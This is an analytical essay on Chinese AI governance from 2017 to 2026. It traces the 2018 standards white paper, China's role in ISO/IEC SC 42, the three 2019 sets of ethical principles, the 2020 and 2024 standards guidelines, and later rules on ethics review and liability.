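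Ding and colleagues counted these as four separate principles, which is convenient but hides the link between transparency and liability. In the white paper, people need to know how and why a system reached a decision mainly so that they can decide who is liable for it. The last principle is a compromise under which companies should keep records and accept supervision of their algorithms and reviews of their products, but may protect their core parameters as trade secrets. The white paper acknowledged that neither business nor government was fully following this principle, and that engineers tended to ignore ethics.

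The 2018 white paper warns that consent to data collection is not enough to protect privacy, because software can infer things people never agreed to reveal, or learn about someone from their friends' behaviour. It also notes that AI makes it easier for the government to collect and use personal data, and says the risks of "improper use" by government departments and their staff deserve enough attention. It proposes no remedy, but the warning is notable in a paper compiled under a ministry. The 2017 plan has nothing comparable in its clauses on risk, and it presents AI's ability to sense "group cognition and psychological changes" as a benefit.

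### Why standards mattered

Ding and colleagues explained that standards in China often work like regulation. Standards fill in the details of higher-level laws, and officials can audit companies against them even when they are not formally binding. A principle included in a standard therefore has a fair chance of affecting products.

Standards bring money and influence abroad. If a company's patented technology becomes part of a standard, as happened with 5G, other manufacturers pay to use it. Chinese officials also wanted what they call a "right to speak" (话语权), because they felt China had been absent when other countries set the rules for the internet. Ding and colleagues counted the word for "standards" 24 times in the 2017 plan, compared with 26 for "policy".

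The white paper also describes an opportunity for China. It says that China and the rest of the world were "basically on the same starting line" in AI standards, and that China could take the lead if it moved fast. It lists 23 standards that China needed urgently, and an appendix covers about 200 that existed or were in development. Safety and ethics standards form a group that applies to all the technical layers, from basic terms to applications.

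Of the 30 contributors that Ding and colleagues listed, 21 were companies, including Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and the Chinese branches of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. The rest were universities and research or standards institutes. None were civil society groups. Ding and colleagues contrasted this with the United States, where bodies such as the AI Now Institute and the Partnership on AI were leading similar discussions. The contrast is somewhat overstated, since technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, but none of the white paper's contributors had the job of representing users or workers.

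### SC 42 and the forecast of Chinese influence

In April 2018 a Chinese delegation led by CESI's vice-president presented the white paper in Beijing, at the first meeting of SC 42. This is the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose standards companies use worldwide. The meeting set up a working group on basic standards and three study groups, on computing methods, trustworthiness and uses of AI. A CESI official became convenor of the group on computing methods. (DigiChina gives the name as Liu Yuli, but ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee's own record, has Tangli Liu.)

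The members also asked ISO to let them work on "societal concerns", which its management board had excluded. The board agreed that year, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024).

Ding and colleagues thought this wide scope and China's strong start could let Chinese participants shape international norms on ethics as well as technology. They expected China's standards bodies to "play a leading role" and warned that independent civil society might lose influence. They acknowledged that the United States had won the secretariat after a hard contest. They saw the choice of Beijing to host the meeting and of Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, to be chairman as a kind of consolation prize.

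China did become an important member of SC 42. By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six of its published standards and were leading five more, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). All six were out by September 2024, when SC 42 had published 32 standards in total, so China had led nearly a fifth of them. By the end of 2025, Chinese experts also convened two of the five main working groups, those on data and on computing methods, up from one a year earlier.

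The forecast about ethics has been less accurate. David Filip, an Irish convenor, ran the trustworthiness group from its start as a study group in 2018 until at least November 2024. SC 42 chose an American to edit its report on trustworthiness, a Briton for bias, a Swede for ethical and societal concerns, and a German for the guidance on risk management. Ding and colleagues had also expected Chinese contributions to concentrate on products and applications, where Chinese companies had the most experience, but most of the six standards are about data, computing and testing.

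One of the six, however, covers the controllability of automated AI systems, which Chinese policy had stressed since 2017. China is also leading the committee's guidance on the risks of generative AI. China's influence on safety therefore seems to be growing, but it came through particular projects and years later than DigiChina's analysts suggested.

Counting by country doesn't show an employer's influence. SC 42's records list Diab as an American, while Ding and colleagues listed him as a Huawei executive. Both descriptions were correct in 2018. ISO lists him as chairman until the end of 2027. Civil society groups also got a formal role. The Partnership on AI and Consumers International joined as liaison organisations in 2019, and the European Trade Union Confederation is now one as well. Liaison organisations can comment on drafts but can't vote.

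China was held back in SC 42 because each country has one vote, however many experts it sends, and because other members became warier. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, in *Strategic technology competition revisited* (2025), note that Chinese proposals have met more scepticism in international standards bodies as the rivalry with the United States has grown. They found that half of the 38 Chinese policy documents they examined mentioned making Chinese standards international, so the ambition had not faded, but China now directs more of this effort at developing countries. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) describes a meeting CESI held in April 2026 about Chinese companies that were still struggling to meet international standards abroad.

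DigiChina's point about domestic standards has proved more accurate. In October 2025 China published a voluntary national standard for assessing how well organisations manage AI risk. CESI has announced trial assessments at software, internet, finance and defence companies, and SESEC expects compliance may soon become a practical condition for doing business.

SC 42 has also influenced Chinese standards. The new standard's account of risk management draws on the SC 42 guidance that the German editor worked on, although the scoring method is Chinese. A planned national standard on generative AI borrows its framework from the international document that China is leading, and experts from Alibaba Cloud are working on both. They expect to change the technical details substantially to suit Chinese conditions. When they presented the proposal in December 2025, many of the Chinese experts attending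 wanted to publish the national version first.

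## The ethical principles of 2019 and the standards guidelines of 2020

In May and June 2019, a little over a year after the white paper, three Chinese bodies published ethical principles for people who build and use AI, all within about three weeks. MOST backed the first and third texts, and MIIT backed the second. The August 2020 guidelines called for technical standards, including some on ethics.

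### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was six months old when it released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019. MOST and the Beijing city government had founded it in November 2018, and its backers included Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, ByteDance and Megvii. Thomas Lehmann described BAAI in *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), an article for DigiChina's 2019 report on AI policy. BAAI planned to give 300 leading AI researchers money and data over three years. They could choose any project that wasn't on a "non-public negative list". Only four of the first 65 researchers worked in the private sector.

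Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran BAAI's centre for AI ethics and safety and led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, according to the official English version. The two universities, two of the Academy's institutes and an industry alliance endorsed the text on the day of its release. The alliance's members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

Seven of the 15 principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. Developers should take "concrete actions" to reduce the risks of their products. Users should know enough about a system to run it as its designers intended, and should be able to withdraw their data or leave a service when something unexpected happens. The governance principles urge caution about applications that could have a huge effect on jobs, and cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

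The official English is also a useful check on later translations. The principle on controlling risks uses "security" for data, "safety and security" for the AI system and "safety" for its surroundings. The drafters clearly had both ideas in mind, which supports DigiChina's choice of "safe/secure" in the other two texts.

Lehmann thought the principles were still vague, but that they could guide later regulation because BAAI brought companies, academics and officials together.

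### The draft Joint Pledge

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published its draft Joint Pledge on 31 May and took comments until 30 June. Danit Gal, who compared the three texts for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, says CAICT drafted the pledge. CAICT had also led the alliance's launch in 2017.

DigiChina's introduction to its translation explains why the draft mattered more than an ordinary trade code. The alliance was close to MIIT, and its 29 vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The draft also used stock phrases of Chinese internet policy, such as "self-discipline", which suggested it would fit with official rules. But DigiChina could not tell whether all the alliance's several hundred members would sign a final version.

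Signatories would protect human freedom and dignity and prevent AI from "weakening and replacing humanity's position". They would take extra care with children's data, keep testing their algorithms for discrimination, and help retrain people who had lost their jobs to AI. Under Article 10, companies would hold ethics reviews and gradually develop ways to supervise the industry. Gal considered this unique among AI principles worldwide, though it would matter only if the pledge went ahead.

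### The Governance Principles

MOST's expert committee published the Governance Principles on 17 June. According to DigiChina's introduction, MOST had set up the committee only in March, the science minister had said in May that it was drafting principles, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee had reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. The Stanford copies of this translation and of the pledge leave out the introductions, so readers still need the older New America pages for them.

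Three of the seven committee members on DigiChina's list were connected to BAAI: Zeng Yi; Huang Tiejun, whom DigiChina listed under Peking University but who was also BAAI's dean; and Yin Qi of Megvii, one of the companies behind BAAI. The Governance Principles are therefore not independent evidence that Chinese experts agreed with the Beijing text.

The eight principles cover harmony, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety and control, shared responsibility, open collaboration and "agile governance". Some are fairly specific. For example, people should be able to revoke permission to use their data, and companies should not monopolise data or platforms.

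Agile governance means dealing with risks quickly as they appear, while letting the industry grow. The committee's Chinese text, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), has "promptly" (及时) before "discover and resolve" risks, but DigiChina's translation omits the word and has only "search for and resolve". In the principle on safety, the Chinese term 抗干扰性 means resistance to interference, which could be background noise or bad lighting as well as a deliberate attack. DigiChina translates it as "tamper-resistance", which suggests only a deliberate attack.

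The first principle calls for "human-machine harmony", which readers have interpreted very differently. Gal connected it with "Optimizing Symbiosis", a phrase in the Beijing text. Zeng Yi explained that phrase through the idea in Chinese philosophy that forms of life evolve in harmony rather than competition. MERICS's 2021 report *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* suggested that "harmony" might instead show an intention to prepare people for more monitoring by AI. Gal's reading has better support because it rests on the account of Zeng, who worked on both texts, while MERICS inferred its reading from the 2017 plan's language on guiding public opinion. Still, officials who use the phrase later may not mean what Zeng meant.

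### Control, transparency, harm and long-term risk

| | Beijing AI Principles | Joint Pledge (draft) | Governance Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | More reliable and controllable systems, and users who can run them as designed | Humans can supervise a system and promptly take over | Systems that people can, in time, audit, supervise and trace |
| Transparency | One part of ethical design | Companies can describe, monitor and reproduce how a system decides | Continuous improvement |
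| Responsibility for harm | Developers consider and reduce risks | Clear duties at each stage, so that the responsible party can be found promptly, and new kinds of insurance | An accountability mechanism for developers, users and beneficiaries |
| Long-term risk | Research on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | Research on "potential risks" | Research on risks from "increasingly advanced AI" |

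The pledge is the most practical of the three on control, transparency and harm. An engineer can test whether and how quickly a driver can take the wheel from a self-driving car, whereas "controllable" alone could mean almost anything. Under the pledge, the purpose of a takeover is to avoid "loss of system control". This probably refers to ordinary malfunctions, and a takeover helps only if somebody notices the problem in time.

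The Beijing text goes furthest on long-term risk. It names both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than people. This was unusual for a state-backed Chinese body in 2019. But the text says only that research on the risks "should be encouraged", without specifying who should do it or pay for it.

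The Governance Principles are a little closer to the Beijing text in Chinese than in English. DigiChina's translation reads "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", which could refer to steady improvements in the systems of 2019. In the Chinese phrase, 未来更高级人工智能 ("more advanced AI of the future"), "future" describes the AI rather than the risks. Zeng Yi had a part in both texts, so it is plausible that the committee had AGI in mind and chose a vaguer term, though the wording doesn't prove it.

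In DigiChina's translation of the same sentence, AI should develop in a direction "beneficial to society". A Chinese copy on Sun Yat-sen University's website has "beneficial to humankind" (人类) instead, so DigiChina may have worked from another version. Anyone quoting the line as evidence of concern about catastrophic risk should check which version they have.

### Principles alongside surveillance

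None of the three texts had a means of enforcement. TechNode, a Chinese technology news site, thought the Beijing AI Principles had more substance than the principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had released the same month. It credited them with acknowledging AGI and superintelligence. But it called them "yet another list of feel-good sentiments" because they had no technical detail on how to build systems that followed them. It found them hard to take seriously while the Chinese government was using AI to watch its citizens and sort them by ethnicity.

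Two years later, MERICS expanded on the point about surveillance, describing how the state used AI against Uighurs in Xinjiang and naming Megvii among several companies associated with software for tracking minorities. A Megvii executive had sat on the committee that called for the elimination of "bias and discrimination". Megvii had its own AI ethics committee, but one person listed as a member said he had never joined.

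In MERICS's account, China's leaders see no contradiction, because they rank stability and national security above privacy and individual rights. MERICS didn't conclude that the interest in ethics was fake. Under the first of the Governance Principles, developers should safeguard "societal security" and respect human rights. The principle doesn't specify which comes first if they conflict, but on MERICS's reading, societal security would.

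Article 11 of the pledge offers the best reply to the charge of vagueness. Signatories would help write standards, make principles such as controllability, transparency and privacy more measurable, and build the ability to assess them. The Beijing text similarly calls for more detailed guidelines for each field. This plan was reasonable and answers much of TechNode's complaint about missing detail.

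It does much less to answer MERICS. A standard can limit the error rate of a face recognition system or require the operator to keep logs, but it doesn't settle whether the police should use the system to pick out members of an ethnic group. A more accurate system could make such persecution more effective.

### The standards guidelines of 2020

Five bodies issued the guidelines in August 2020: the national standards agency, the Cyberspace Administration, the NDRC, MOST and MIIT. They wanted preparatory research on more than 20 key standards, including ethics standards, by 2021. By 2023 they wanted a platform for testing and verification and an initial system of AI standards, with priority for data, algorithms, systems and services.

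The 2020 guidelines have eight parts, but their layout is close to that of the 2018 white paper. The white paper had five layers, and the guidelines split two of them in half.

| White paper, 2018 | Guidelines, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Basic general standards |
| Platforms and support | Supporting technology and products; software and hardware platforms |
| Key technologies | General technologies, such as machine learning; technologies for particular fields, such as speech |
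| Products and services | Products and services |
| Applications | Industry applications |
| Safety and ethics, across all layers | Security and ethics, across all parts |

In CSET's translation, the purpose of the security and ethics part is to "establish a compliance system for AI". The half on security and privacy has six groups of standards:

- basic terms, principles and requirements
- data, algorithms and models, including their reliability
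- technology and systems, including open-source frameworks
- management and services, including supply chains
- testing and evaluation
- products and applications, with smart door locks, smart speakers, automated risk control and customer service among the first

The group on testing comes closest to the aim of Article 11 of the pledge, since it would provide measures for the security of algorithms and the risks of applications. The half on ethics is much less detailed. It covers the effects of AI on "traditional moral ethics and the legal order" and names healthcare, transport and emergency rescue as the main areas for research. Its description does not mention human takeover, liability for harm or more advanced AI in the future.

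Other parts of the guidelines support MERICS's worry. They call for standards on recognising people by face, voice, gait and DNA, and for "public security" systems that combine video analysis with biometric recognition to give early warnings. Common data formats make such equipment easier to connect, so the programme meant to make ethics measurable would also help to build surveillance systems.

### What became of the standards

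Four of the five bodies issued new guidelines in 2024, and CSET translated them as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025). MOST did not take part, which is consistent with its loss of influence over AI policy. The guidelines aim for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, and add large models, AI agents and robots that learn from their surroundings to the topics covered.

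"Security and ethics" became "safety and governance", although "security" and "safety" translate the same Chinese word here. The new part is more specific about ethics than the old one, with standards planned for ethical risk assessment, fairness, explainability and ethics reviews. Public security and "smart courts" are no longer on the list of applications. Their removal means only that these guidelines, which are for the AI industry, no longer include plans for police or court standards under those headings, not that the police or the courts stopped using AI.

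CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) listed 21 national standards on safety and governance, 14 of them cybersecurity standards. Only one, on managing ethics review committees, had ethics in its title, and it was still a proposal, as were ten of the others. CESI also described ethics and safety as an area in urgent need of standards. Progress was slow, since the 2020 guidelines had aimed to finish research on the first ethics standards by 2021.

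Three of the 21 were already out, including one on basic safety requirements for generative AI services. In the introduction to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET questions how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

Work on measurement has gone further. CESI built a benchmark for large models that includes tests of legal compliance, privacy protection and "value alignment". It used the benchmark to evaluate language models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, and drew up a list of approved models, though the work report includes no safety scores. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had also begun work on a safety benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and false answers.

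### From principles to binding rules

Privacy was the first of the 2019 principles with a clear counterpart in national law. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people withdraw their consent, as the Governance Principles had recommended. While the law was still a draft, MERICS warned that China's data rules would restrict companies but leave the government almost free to collect the data it wanted.

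Ethics reviews, which the Joint Pledge had proposed in Article 10, became compulsory for many AI projects in April 2026. MIIT, MOST and eight other bodies issued trial measures covering any AI research or development that may pose ethical risks. Universities, companies and other organisations must set up ethics committees, and those without a suitable one must use an outside review centre. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has an unofficial translation of the measures.

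Before starting work, a project's leader submits a plan, an account of the data and algorithms, an assessment of the ethical risks and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It then checks the project at least once a year and can suspend or stop it. A second review by outside experts is necessary for three kinds of project:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
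- systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems where there are risks to safety or health

Projects can skip the second review if other rules, such as those on generative AI, already make ethics a condition of approval.

Several of the committee's questions closely resemble the texts of 2019. The committee must ask whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" the system's basic operation, whether the developers have disclosed how it works and what could go wrong, and whether logs allow people to trace what happened. Ideas that were voluntary in 2019 are now part of a compulsory procedure. The resemblance doesn't prove direct influence, because the measures don't name the 2019 texts among their legal bases and similar principles exist in many countries.

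One weakness of the procedure is that the first reviewer is usually the organisation's own committee, which may be reluctant to stop a valuable project. Another is enforcement. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* notes that the measures have no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws, such as data and cybersecurity laws. The reviews also have a political side. CSET's introduction to the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes them as a check that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order".

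China is also starting to write responsibility for harm into law, at least for cars. In August 2026 its legislature began considering a revised road safety law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. The draft would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while a car is driving itself, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). The pledge called for this kind of clear assignment of duties, and the law would fill part of the gap in national law that Lucero pointed out in 2020.

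Policy on long-term risk has made the least progress. None of the review criteria in the 2026 measures refers to AGI or more advanced AI. In May 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee published guidelines with nine ethical principles, many of them close to those of 2019. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) includes the phrase "Control Remains with Humans" and lists a challenge to "human dominance" among the possible effects of AI. But the guidelines are a reference document, and following them is voluntary.

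Plans for broader safety standards, covering AI from development to deployment, emerged in November 2026. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, links the plans to fears that AI could escape human control, but does not say when the standards would apply.
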